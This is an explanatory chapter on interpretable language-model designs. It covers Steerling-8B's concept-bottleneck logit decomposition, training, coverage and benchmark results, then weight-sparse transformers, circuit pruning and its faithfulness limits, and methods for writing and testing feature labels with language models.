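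## Models whose output is a sum of named concepts

In query circuits and attribution graphs, people label the components after finding them. Developers can instead choose the concepts first and train a network to express its output through them. Guide Labs took this approach with Steerling-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters released in February 2026. The announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), presents the model as the first interpretable one that can trace any token it generates to the prompt, to concepts people understand and to the training data. The claim about concepts relies on every logit being exactly equal to the sum of the contributions of named concepts, those of unnamed concepts and a remainder.

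### Concept bottlenecks

Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020. Such a model first turns an input x into scores for a list of concepts c, then computes the answer y from those scores alone:

x → c → y

A classifier of bird photographs might give "red breast" a score of 0.9 and "webbed feet" a score of 0. If the step from concepts to species is linear and "red breast" has a weight of 3 for "robin", this concept adds 2.7 to the logit for "robin". Training requires photographs labelled with both their concepts and their species, and penalises errors in predicting either.

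In this strict design, the whole prediction comes from named concepts, so the list must contain everything the answer depends on. That is difficult when the subject is birds and unrealistic when the text can be about anything. According to Madsen and colleagues, Ismail and colleagues adapted the design to generative models in 2024 by adding a second group of concepts, which are unlabeled and learned by the model. Steerling-8B has both groups, plus a remainder for whatever they miss. Each addition lets more of the prediction bypass the named concepts.

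### Three terms in every logit

Steerling-8B is a transformer with 32 layers. A concept module sits between the last layer and the multiplication that produces the logits. At each token position it receives the last hidden state h, a vector of 4,096 numbers, and two small networks, f and g, compute concept activations from it:

k = σ(f(h))

u = σ(g(h))

The function σ squeezes each score into the range from 0 to 1. The vector k contains the activations of 33,732 known concepts, which have labels, and u contains those of 101,196 unknown concepts, which do not. Each concept also has a learned direction, K_i or U_j. The module weights the directions by their activations, adds them up, and calculates what is left of h:

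k̂ = Σ_i k_i K_i

û = Σ_j u_j U_j

ε = h − k̂ − û

It then passes on the total, h̄ = k̂ + û + ε. The last multiplication is linear, so the logit of token y, whose stored vector is W_y, has three terms:

ℓ_y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

The known term is a sum of one number per concept, k_i (K_i·W_y). The finished model keeps only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest unknown ones at each position, so the full list for one logit has at most 160 concepts and a remainder.

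Suppose the model has to complete "The striker scored a late", and the leading candidates are "goal" and "winner". With made-up numbers, the sums could look like this:

| Term | "goal" | "winner" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known concept "football" | +3.0 | +2.8 | +0.2 |
| Known concept "match reports" | +1.0 | +1.1 | −0.1 |
| Unknown concepts | +3.0 | +1.6 | +1.4 |
| Remainder | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
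| Logit | 6.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |

If we set the activation of "football" to zero and leave the other terms alone, the logit for "goal" falls by exactly 3.0.

### Where the labels come from

No suitable library of concepts existed, so Guide Labs built one, called Atlas. A language model attached about 500 million short tags to 44 million passages. The researchers grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups, had the language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. A smaller model then marked which concepts appear in each of roughly 11 billion passages of training text.

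The "correct" labels that Steerling-8B learns from are therefore another model's predictions. A language model rated the relevance of predicted labels on new passages from 1 to 5, where 3 means the concept is moderately present. The ratings averaged 2.94, while concepts taken from the original tags had averaged 3.50.

### Four losses

Training minimises the sum of four losses, all with equal weight:

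L = L_LM + L_concept + L_rec + L_indep

L_LM is the ordinary language-modelling loss. Training hides some of the words, and the loss is high if the model gives those words a low probability. The loss applies to the output of the concept module, so the model learns to predict words from h̄.

L_concept compares the known activations with the labels. A label covers a passage of around 150 tokens, or 256 in mathematics and code, and does not specify which word expresses the concept. The loss therefore uses the probability that concept c appears at least once among the hidden words of the passage:

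k_c(passage) = 1 − Π_t (1 − k_c,t)

If "football" has an activation of 0.5 at two hidden words and 0 at the others, the result is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. For a passage labelled "football", the loss falls as this number approaches 1, wherever in the passage the activation occurs.

L_rec trains the unknown concepts to supply whatever the labels leave out:

L_rec = |û − (h − k̂*)|²

Here k̂* is the value k̂ would have if every known activation matched its label. The remainder is zero when û equals its target and the known activations match their labels.

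L_indep penalises correlations between k̂ and û, so that the unknown concepts don't duplicate the known ones.

None of the four losses directly encourages the model to base a large share of its prediction on the known concepts, and the unknown concepts are explicitly meant to capture everything else. Training randomly sets the remainder to zero, at a rate of 10% in the main phase and 30% later, which discourages the model from depending on it.

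### Correct labels in early training

Early in training, the known activations are little better than guesses, so the module uses the labels in their place, a technique called teacher forcing. The probability of this substitution falls from 100% to 50% during the main phase of training, which covers 1.2 trillion tokens. It falls to zero during a second phase of 150 billion tokens, because labels aren't available once the model is in use. The unknown concepts have no labels, so for them the module substitutes the target h − k̂*.

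Teacher forcing also helps keep a concept's direction close to its label. To measure this, Madsen and colleagues list the tokens that each direction promotes most and ask a language model to rate from 1 to 5 how well they match the label. In small test models, the rating stalled at about 2.6 when the rate of substitution fell to zero during the main phase, but reached about 3.7 when it fell only to 50%. The two versions predicted text equally well. The final Steerling-8B scores 3.81.

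### The mask token as a trained baseline

The concept sum does not show which words of the prompt mattered. To identify them, Steerling-8B uses its mask token as a baseline. The model is a masked diffusion model, trained to restore words that have been replaced with this token. It generates text in blocks of 64 mask tokens, filling in the position it is most confident about at each step. Through training, the mask token has come to mean that there is no information about its position.

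The simplest attribution for word i is the fall in the logit when the mask token takes its place:

α_i = ℓ_y(x) − ℓ_y(x with word i masked)

Both runs use the kind of input the model was trained on. To keep this true when it later trained the model to follow instructions, Guide Labs masked words in both the user's messages and the answers. The equivalent training for LLaDA, a similar model, masked words only in the answers.

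Steerling-8B's reported scores come from integrated gradients along a straight line from the mask token's vector to the word's vector. In training, every position holds either a word or a mask, so only the two ends of this line occur, although Madsen and colleagues describe all the states on it as ones the model was trained on. Masking one word at a time avoids the blended vectors in between, but it requires a separate run for each word, and the attributions no longer have the summation property.

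Masking a word also differs from removing it. If we mask "striker" in the example, the input still shows that a word belongs there, and the model may well infer "striker" or "forward" from the rest. A word that is easy to guess can therefore get a low attribution even if the model relied on it.

Steerling-8B retrieves the training passages whose representations most resemble its output. Madsen and colleagues say this measures similarity and does not show that those passages caused the output.

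### How much of a prediction the concepts carry

Madsen and colleagues measure coverage with a score they call concept contribution:

(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

They average it over predictions on text that the model did not train on.

| Steerling-8B after | Known and unknown concepts together | Remainder | Known concepts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main phase | 85.1% | 14.9% | Not reported |
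| Second phase | 87.6% | 12.4% | Not reported |
| Instruction training | 89.3% | 10.7% | Not reported |

For "goal" in the example, the score is (4 + 3) / 8, or 87.5%, and known concepts account for half of the total. If the known concepts had instead contributed 0.5 and the unknown ones 6.5, the logit would still be 6 and the score 87.5%, but known concepts would account for only about 6% of the total.

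The share of nearly 90% therefore covers the whole concept module, both labelled and unknown concepts. The labelled concepts, which a person can look up, could account for anywhere from almost none to almost all of that share. An unknown concept with an activation of 0.7 explains no more to a reader than the remainder does. Steerling-8B's developers require an explanation to state how much of the prediction its units account for, but they have not published that figure for the labelled concepts.

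The combined share grows with training. It rose from 62% to 85% over the main phase, and in a series of smaller models it was higher for those trained with more computation. Madsen and colleagues fitted two curves to the smaller models, with different implications for the remainder:

| Curve based on | Variation explained | Predicted share for Steerling-8B | Share at unlimited scale |
|---|---|---|---|
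| Total computation | 50% | 91.5% | 100% |
| Model size and amount of text | 88% | 84.4% | 86% |

The value measured after the second phase was 87.6%, which is between the two predictions. On the first curve the remainder eventually falls to zero, but on the second, which fits the smaller models much better, it levels off at about a seventh of the total. Neither curve separates known from unknown concepts, so unknown concepts could account for the entire rise.

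Even a small remainder can matter a good deal to how well a model predicts. When Madsen and colleagues trained small models without one, the concept contribution was 100% by construction, but the models predicted text much worse. Their accuracy on HellaSwag, a four-option test where guessing gives 25%, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. Guide Labs therefore kept the remainder. It also accepted a larger one to save memory. Compressing the table of unknown directions to a fifteenth of its size lowered the concept contribution in a small model from about 90% to 80%.

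### The cost in capability

To measure how much the concept module hurts performance, Madsen and colleagues trained small diffusion models and ordinary next-token predictors with and without it. In both families, as computation increased, prediction error fell at least as fast with the module as without it. They conclude that the module imposes a small penalty that stays fixed as models scale.

They also note that the models' improvement with size looks steeper than it otherwise would because the concept library has the same number of entries in every model. The library takes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model and 4% in Steerling-8B, so it handicaps the smallest models most. Even so, the fitted curve predicted Steerling-8B's loss fairly well, at 2.61 against a measured 2.72, although Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much computation as the largest models used to fit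 the curve.

Comparisons with other models are harder to interpret. These are average scores on seven benchmarks before instruction training:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 |

The six other models average 57.8, so Steerling-8B is about 11% behind. According to Madsen and colleagues, those models used between 2 and 16 times as much computation as Steerling-8B. The gap is wider after instruction training, when Steerling-8B averages 33.6 on six benchmarks and five comparable models average 45.4.

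Some of the shortfall came from training choices unrelated to the concepts. Madsen and colleagues found that they had masked too many words late in the main phase, which lowered the model's score on the knowledge test MMLU by about a quarter from its peak, and that the training text contained too little mathematics and code. The second phase repaired much of this. Measuring how much the concepts themselves reduce performance at this scale would require a second model of the same size, trained in the same way but without the concept module.

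### The remainder gives back the original state

The sum is exact because of how the module defines the remainder. Substituting its formula into the total gives

h̄ = k̂ + û + (h − k̂ − û) = h

*Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) sets out the model's calculation step by step. The last steps remove the concept information from the token vectors and then add it back, so outside training the module passes on exactly the state it received. The three terms would still add up exactly to the logit if the activations were random. Error nodes make attribution graphs exact in the same way.

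This also affects interventions. If we set "football" to zero and the module recalculates the remainder, the remainder's contribution to "goal" rises from −1.0 to +2.0 and the logit stays at 6.0. The logit falls to 3.0 only if we hold the remainder at its old value. The promised match between a concept's strength and the effect of removing it therefore depends on holding the remainder fixed. That is a reasonable convention, but the match then follows from algebra, and we learn nothing new about the model from it.

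The connection between the concepts and the prediction has to come from training. L_concept pushes the model to put information about the labels into h, and randomly removing the remainder pushes it to make k̂ and û good enough to predict words. One could check how well this worked by deleting the remainder from the finished Steerling-8B and counting how often its top word changes. Madsen and colleagues describe a test that removes the remainder before training, in small models, so it doesn't measure this.

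*Steerling-8B*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the related worry that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions.

Madsen and colleagues tested steering with 72 random concepts. They added each concept's direction to the hidden states in several layers, and a language model rated from 0 to 2 how strongly the resulting text expressed the concept and how well it read.

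| Method | Concept present | Quality of text |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Steering, after the main phase | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Steering, after the second phase | 1.25 | 1.06 |

The directions can influence what the model writes, but after the main phase, steering failed on many of the rarer concepts, and roughly a third never became active however strongly the researchers added them. The second phase included training that rewarded the model for responding to added directions, so the later scores mainly show that this training worked. A model can respond to an added direction without having used it for its ordinary predictions, as with the dormant pathways in GPT-2 small.

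### What happens before the last step

The sum does not explain how the model computed the concept activations. The list for "goal" includes "football" with a contribution of 3.0, but it does not show how the 32 transformer layers got from "striker" to "football". If a model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the concept sum for "Austin" might include "Texas". It could not show whether the model first worked out the state and then looked up its capital, which is the kind of step that attribution graphs try to trace.

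Madsen and colleagues would not dispute this, since they don't claim that the whole model is transparent. Their guarantee is narrower than the phrase "inherently interpretable" suggests, and it does not cover most of the computation behind an individual prediction.

### Information beyond the label

The "sports" unit that also encodes gender is an example of concept leakage, which Mahinpei and colleagues described in 2021. Suppose "football" has an activation of 0.5 in most texts about football but 0.6 when the home side wins. This difference slightly shifts every logit that the concept affects, so the model can use it to predict words, but a reader would see only a somewhat larger number for "football".

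The language-modelling loss encourages leakage, because any extra information that improves predictions lowers the loss. Teacher forcing counteracts this by using labels, which are either present or absent and so can't hide information in the difference between 0.5 and 0.6. This protection weakens as the model switches to its own activations, and it disappears during the second phase. From then on, only the concept loss ties the activations to the labels, and that loss is the same for an activation of 0.6 at one word as for activations of 0.5 at one word and 0.2 at another.

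A concept's direction can also affect words unrelated to its label. When Madsen and colleagues tried to suppress the concept "academic and commercial publishing" by subtracting its direction, words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely, because the direction had been lowering their probability. They fixed this for steering by subtracting only from the words that a concept promotes. In an ordinary prediction, the direction still makes "breakpoints" less likely, so an accurate explanation would have to list the publishing concept among the reasons the model did not write that word.

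The division between concepts is not unique either. Steerling-8B has 134,928 concept directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so the directions have to overlap, and different combinations of activations can add up to the same hidden state. L_indep is meant to keep at least the known and unknown parts distinct. It fell from 1.91 to 1.55 in the second phase of training but rose to 2.86 after instruction training, so the two parts overlap most in the version people would talk to.

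Madsen and colleagues answer the general charge of arbitrariness by pointing out that their concept library is fixed before training. Two sparse autoencoders can find different features in the same network, but two training runs of Steerling-8B would at least use the same named concepts. This makes explanations easier to compare, though the two runs might still give "football" different strengths on the same sentence.

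### Topics and particular words

A concept that supports every candidate word equally does not explain why the model chose one of them. In the example, known concepts contribute 4.0 of the 6.0 logit for "goal" but only 0.1 of its 1.0 lead over "winner". Unknown concepts contribute 1.4 to the lead, and the remainder reduces it by 0.5. The football topic does not explain why the model chose "goal" over "winner", since both are football words, but someone who read only the first column of the table would conclude that it does.

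Those numbers are invented, and another example could favour the known concepts. But the problem is probably common, because all but 126 of the library's 33,732 labels describe what a passage is about, and a topic can't explain why a sentence needs "the" instead of "a". The exceptions cover tone, references to demographic groups and alignment. Steerling-8B also displays concept scores by passage, adding up each concept's contributions over all the words. These totals are better suited to explaining why a passage turned to football than why it contains the word "goal".

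Madsen and colleagues call the fixed library of topics and the passage-level labels first choices that later work should improve. They have already labelled about 400 million tokens word by word, but used these labels only to train the model's response to steering. A simpler improvement, which needs no new training, would be to show what separated the chosen word from its closest rival, since the same sum that explains one logit also explains the difference between two.

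### Outside tests and rival designs

All the results for coverage, capability and steering come from Guide Labs, the company that built the model. Many also depend on a single language model, Mistral Small 3.1, which wrote the tags for Atlas, named the concepts, rated how well the directions match those names, and judged the steered text. If Mistral tends to find its own labels convincing, readers could not tell from the ratings. Guide Labs did have people check a sample of the names.

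*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) used Steerling-8B's concept activations in research on medical questions. It concludes that mechanistic methods cannot correct a language model's errors despite near-perfect internal representations. This is relevant to the promise that users can diagnose an answer through its concepts and then repair it, but not to whether the sum is correct or how much of it is labeled. The paper also calls the concept library medical, but about 8% of the concepts are medical, so a library built for medicine might give better results.

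Sun and colleagues built concept bottleneck language models in 2025 with short lists of concepts for particular tasks, such as the categories of news articles. A short list is easier for a person to check, but it cannot cover general text. PRISM, which Ley and colleagues presented in 2026, forms each prediction as a weighted mixture of a few learned, unnamed prototypes, each tied to a group of similar training examples. The weights are never negative, so no prototype can cancel another. A person would have to work out from the examples what a prototype stands for. Madsen and colleagues, who are competitors, say that all such designs have so far run at a much smaller scale than Steerling-8B.

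## Models trained to use few connections

Steerling-8B uses labelled concepts only at its last step, after 32 unlabelled layers. Another approach is to make the whole computation simple enough to follow by training a network with most of its weights held at zero, so that each unit receives information from only a few others. A person can then try to trace the path from the prompt to the answer along the remaining connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this at OpenAI with models trained on Python code (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025).

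### Training with most weights at zero

The models resemble GPT-2, and most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers. Training starts with every weight free to vary. After each update, the procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The number kept falls over the first half of training, until about one weight in a thousand remains in the sparsest models. At most a quarter of the units at each location can be active.

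Suppose the outputs of 20 neurons depend on whether some code is inside a quotation. If the model spreads that information over ten numbers in the residual stream, each neuron needs ten weights to read it, for a total of 200. If a single number holds the information, 20 weights are enough. Ordinary training does little to favor the second arrangement, but a tight limit on the number of nonzero weights does favor it. Under such a limit, each unit should therefore have fewer roles, and superposition should decrease.

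Leo Gao's post *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* contrasts this approach with methods that only make features active less often. Such features can still interact with many others, whereas zero weights guarantee few interactions. Gao accepts the drawback of having to train a new model in order to get clean circuits.

### Pruning out a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as a single or a double closing quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. The search can switch off individual neurons, individual channels of an attention head, and individual reads from or writes to the residual stream. They call these units nodes. A node that is off keeps its average value over ordinary training text. With the model's weights fixed,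 the search minimises

task loss + λ × number of nodes left on

where λ sets how strongly it favours small circuits. Most circuits had a target loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. The same switches apply to every prompt in the task, so a person explains one prediction by following the shared circuit on that prompt.

At any given task loss, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Switching off a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

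The procedure also rescales and shifts each circuit's final logits to make its probabilities more accurate, so the circuit's output depends on fitted constants that are not part of the network. Gao and colleagues are unsure whether this adjustment is justified in general. The procedure does not require the circuit's logits to equal the model's.

### From an opening quotation mark to a closing one

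The circuit for closing a Python string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. The first MLP writes two signals at the opening quotation mark, one for the presence of a mark and one for its type. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text.

| Step | String opened with a double mark | String opened with a single mark |
|---|---|---|
| "Quote detector" signal at the opening mark | Positive | Positive |
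| "Quote type" signal at the opening mark | Positive | Negative |
| Where the head attends from the last token | Opening mark | Opening mark |
| Signal the head copies to the last token | Positive | Negative |
| Closing mark with the higher logit | Double | Single |

This account explains why the head attends to the mark, which an attribution graph with fixed attention does not. The last token's query is roughly constant, so the head attends wherever the quote detector is positive. To test this simplification on ordinary training text, Gao and colleagues replaced the query with a constant, which raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token. Setting the query to zero raised the loss by 0.000147, so the constant preserves most of the query's usefulness.

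The circuit uses only nine of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the network. Only some nodes keep the same meaning on all kinds of code, so a label such as "quote type" may not be accurate outside this task.

### Predicting mistakes from a circuit

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an open-bracket signal over all the tokens so far, and another compares the average with a threshold. Suppose the signal is 1 at each open bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two open brackets in ten tokens averages 0.2, and a flat list with one averages 0.1, so the threshold separates them. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens with no new open brackets, its average falls to 0.05, and the model should wrongly close it with one bracket.

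Gao and colleagues found that the full model does make this mistake on long lists. They also caused the opposite mistake by putting unmatched open brackets in a code comment before a flat list. These tests are good evidence for the circuit, because it predicts how the full model behaves on inputs outside the original task.

The simplified drawing of this circuit has only 7 nodes and 4 connections, but it leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons. In places, Gao and colleagues removed parts that seemed redundant and rescaled others to compensate. They interpreted three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The third tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string, and they describe it only in outline.

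### Small circuits that the model does not use

Searching for the smallest circuit can also produce a misleading one. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the method on small models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits than a dense model, though on one of three tasks only some did.

One task was to complete sentences such as "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she". Drori replaced the correct answers with nonsense ones, "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes gave the nonsense answers with more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task. Nothing in training rewarded the nonsense rule, so the search must have assembled the circuit from parts that normally do other things.

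The explanation based on a circuit for the real task left out an important step. The full model's attention head attends strongly to the name, but the head in the pruned circuit attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because its remaining channels respond only to names.

Another task used sentences such as "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her", where the pronoun matches the first name. Drori pruned only on prompts whose two names had different genders. On these prompts, a circuit can output the pronoun that matches the first name's gender or the one opposite to the second name's gender, and be right either way. Of 100 searches, 77 reached the target loss, and many of those produced circuits that used only the second rule. These circuits gave the wrong pronoun when both names had the same gender, although the full model was right about 81% of the time. Both kinds of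 circuit give the model's answer on any one of the original prompts, but only the first kind could show how the model reached it.

Drori blames the pruning and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. The pruning replaced removed nodes with zeros. Replacing them with their average values might have given more faithful circuits, but would have taken about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. Normalisation also contributed, because removing most nodes shrinks the residual stream and the final rescaling then amplifies whatever is left. Holding the scale at its original value led to much larger circuits but did not reliably remove the wrong rule.

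A researcher who works on parameter decomposition suggested in reply that the test should search for the most damaging combination of nodes to remove, as VPD does. Gao and colleagues also accept that their circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing.

### The meaning of individual weights

Examining each connection separately is one way around the pruning problem. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one MLP weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. They then had a language model write a short rule for those places, such as "after a speech verb", and tested the rule on new text.

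A rule passes if restoring the weight only where the rule applies recovers at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovers at most 25%. The rule must also apply to no more than half of all positions, which excludes rules that apply almost everywhere.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a rule that held on new text |
|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 9.6% |
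| Dense, simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense, general text | 0.4% |

In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with large effects passed. So sparse training seems to give individual connections clearer roles, but most still have no short description that holds across all text. This is less of a problem for explaining a single prediction, since a weight with several roles may play only one of them on a given prompt.

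### Few active neurons

Korznikov and colleagues limited the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights in their Sparse Transformer, the small model trained on children's stories. At each token position, at most 8 neurons are active in each of its five MLP layers, or 40 in total. Each neuron still connects to all 256 numbers in the residual stream, so the computation is small only because few neurons are active at once.

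The neurons are also easier to label than those of a dense model. GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions of 100 neurons and used them to predict which new texts would activate each neuron. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model with similar prediction error. Guessing would give 50%.

The circuit that predicts "eat" after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" has 11 neurons, and their roles give a short step-by-step explanation of the prediction. Some neurons in the first layer respond to "for", "something" and "to". Others in the first two layers represent hunger and a named character. Neurons in the last three layers promote verbs, including "eat".

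Korznikov and colleagues tested the hunger neuron by setting its activation to −5 times its normal value. "Eat", "eating" and "ate" became much less likely, while unrelated verbs such as "spin" and "wonder" became more likely. The direction of the effect fits the label, but ReLU never gives this neuron a negative activation, so no prompt can produce the state they tested. The circuit also omits the attention that carries information about hunger to the last word.

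The 15 other prompts show how much such circuits vary. These are the scores at the smallest size that reached a faithfulness of 0.95:

| Predicted word | Neurons | Faithfulness (1 is best) | Completeness (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| eat | 11 | 0.956 | 0.198 |
| cry | 15 | 0.989 | 0.009 |
| door | 49 | 0.952 | 0.016 |
| mirror | 3 | 0.961 | 0.905 |

The median circuit had 12 neurons. The circuit for "cry" includes nearly all the neurons responsible. For "mirror", after "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons are enough to produce the answer, but without them the model still gives "mirror" about 90% of its original probability. Those three neurons are one of several routes to the word, so they don't fully explain the prediction. When Korznikov and colleagues allowed 20 neurons for every prompt, 11 of the 16 circuits had a completeness score of 0.2 or better.

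### The cost in capability and computation

With a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Gao and colleagues found that widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes circuits smaller and predictions better, because each unit then has fewer connections. Longer training also improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

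Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar capability, in training and in use. This is partly because graphics chips multiply solid blocks of numbers very quickly, but scattered nonzero weights do not form such blocks. An H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks and only about 60 trillion on its general-purpose circuits. Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models of this kind will never be as efficient as dense ones.

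Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, fewer than the 124 million parameters of GPT-2 small. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still lists this as unsolved. Gao and colleagues also warn that even if larger sparse models become affordable, capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

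Limiting active neurons looks much cheaper. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 versions of their model and fitted the prediction loss by

L = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the number of neurons per layer divided by the width of the residual stream, and K is the number that can be active. Reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the MLPs about 2.3 times wider cancels the increase. However, all 35 models were tiny, and in the widest and sparsest one almost 23% of the neurons were practically never active. Nobody has shown that the formula holds for models trained on general text.

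Larger models can be trained to use sparse attention. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* reports that a model with seven billion parameters kept only 0.44% of its attention connections, while its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Its MLPs remained dense, so the training simplified how information moves between words but not how the model processes it at each word.

### Whether a sparse model explains a dense one

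An explanation of a sparse model's prediction is about that model, but most people want to understand the dense models they already use. Gao and colleagues think both kinds may learn the same basic mechanisms. Dense models of similar capability also make the mistake with long lists. The same tokens are hard for sparse and dense models to predict, and their losses agree about as well as those of two dense models trained from different random starting values.

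This evidence concerns only behaviour so, as with networks A and B, it doesn't establish how the model computes its output. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* gives another example, with two small models that add two-digit numbers. Both get the right sum, but the ordinary model spreads information about each token over all positions, while the model trained with a penalty on attention moves it along a few links that a person can follow. A description of those links would be wrong for the ordinary model.

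Even when a dense layer closely imitates a sparse one, their neurons do not match one to one. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to reproduce the output of a sparse layer of 8,192. Each sparse neuron corresponded mainly to about 20 dense neurons, but each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron combined words for body parts with expressions of time. Labels from the sparse layer could therefore apply to groups of dense neurons, at least when the dense layer was trained to imitate the sparse one, but existing dense models were not trained this way.

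To link the two kinds of model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them before every attention block and MLP. Training rewarded accurate translation and penalised changes in the dense model's predictions when computation switched from one model to the other partway through.

They then took a prompt with a double quotation mark and changed the sparse model's "quote type" signal to its value for a single mark. When they translated this change into the dense model, the probability of a single closing mark rose steeply. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results suggest the dense model represents similar information but, as with the dormant pathways in GPT-2 small, they do not show that it uses the same circuit. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary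 and tested bridges only on a four-layer dense model.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a separate model. They approximate a dense model's weight matrix as the product of two sparse ones:

W ≈ A × B

Each unit between A and B reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, so researchers can remove it and measure the effect. When the units and transcoders matched the original model equally well, circuits built from the units had fewer connections, and fitting the units took less than 1% of the data needed to fit the transcoders.

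This method stays closer to the original model, but errors still accumulate when it replaces many matrices. To replace all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, Yan and colleagues had to retrain the remaining nonzero values, so the resulting circuits again belong to a slightly different model. In Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, they replaced only one matrix.

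## Whether people can read the labels and follow the whole account

A readable explanation needs labels that are true of their components, and it must be short enough to follow. The circuit for closing a Python string has only nine connections, so its diagram fits on a page, but the diagram helps a reader only if labels such as "quote type" are right. Accuracy and brevity often conflict. Using one label such as "sport" for many components can shorten the account, but it describes each component less exactly than a narrower label such as "names of Argentine footballers" would.

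### How a language model writes and tests a label

A sparse autoencoder can have hundreds of thousands of features, too many for people to label by hand. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) outlines the usual procedure. Researchers collect texts that activate a feature and ask a language model to describe what the texts have in common. They then measure how well another language model, given that description, predicts the feature's activations on new texts.

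Some tests measure how well a description predicts the strength of a feature's activation. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sorts documents into bins by how strongly they activate a feature, with an extra bin for documents that don't activate it. A language model reads the feature's description and guesses the bin of each of 50 documents. The score is the rank correlation between the guesses and the true bins, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and about 0 if the description is no help.

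Other tests ask only for a choice between two answers. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, scored descriptions of 16,384 features from the model Gemma-2 9B in three ways:

- **Detection:** a language model has to tell texts that activate the feature from random texts that don't.
- **Fuzzing:** every text activates the feature, and the language model has to judge whether the marked words are the ones responsible or random others.
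- **Embedding:** a program turns the description and the texts into vectors and checks whether the activating texts lie closer to the description.

Guessing scores 0.5 on all three, and a perfect description scores 1. A high detection score with a low fuzzing score suggests that the description identifies the right topic but not the words the feature responds to. For example, the description "football" would score well on detection for a feature that responds only to the word "penalty" in football reports, but it would not help anyone pick out that word.

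All of these tests concern what activates a feature. Explaining a logit also requires knowing how the feature affects the output, and a label that correctly describes what activates the feature can still be wrong about that effect. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, therefore treats the two as separate claims.

### Labels that fit only the strongest examples

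Suppose a feature is most active on "Paris", less active on other European capitals, and inactive on everything else. A language model that is shown only the strongest examples will probably describe it as "Paris". If the test uses 40 of the strongest examples and 40 random inactive texts, this description can score 100%. But if the 40 active texts come equally from four levels of strength, and only the top level mentions Paris, the description correctly classifies 10 of the 40 active texts and all 40 inactive ones, so the score falls to 62.5%.

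A description can also be too broad. "Capital cities" would score 100% against random inactive texts, because few of them mention a capital. If all 40 inactive texts mentioned Tokyo or Nairobi, the description would wrongly select every one and score 50%, no better than guessing.

In 2023, Huang and colleagues applied a stricter standard to descriptions GPT-4 had written of neurons in GPT-2 XL. They tested whether each neuron was active on all the texts that fit its description and on no others. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates.

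More recent tests try to catch both kinds of error. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) draws active texts from every quarter of a feature's activation range, and adds harder inactive texts in which a different feature with a similar direction is active. Two language models write descriptions, and each tests the other's. The survey also recommends difficult inactive examples, and notes that the right ones depend on the label. If we replace "went" with another past-tense verb, a feature labelled "past tense" should stay active, but one labelled "the word 'went'" need not.

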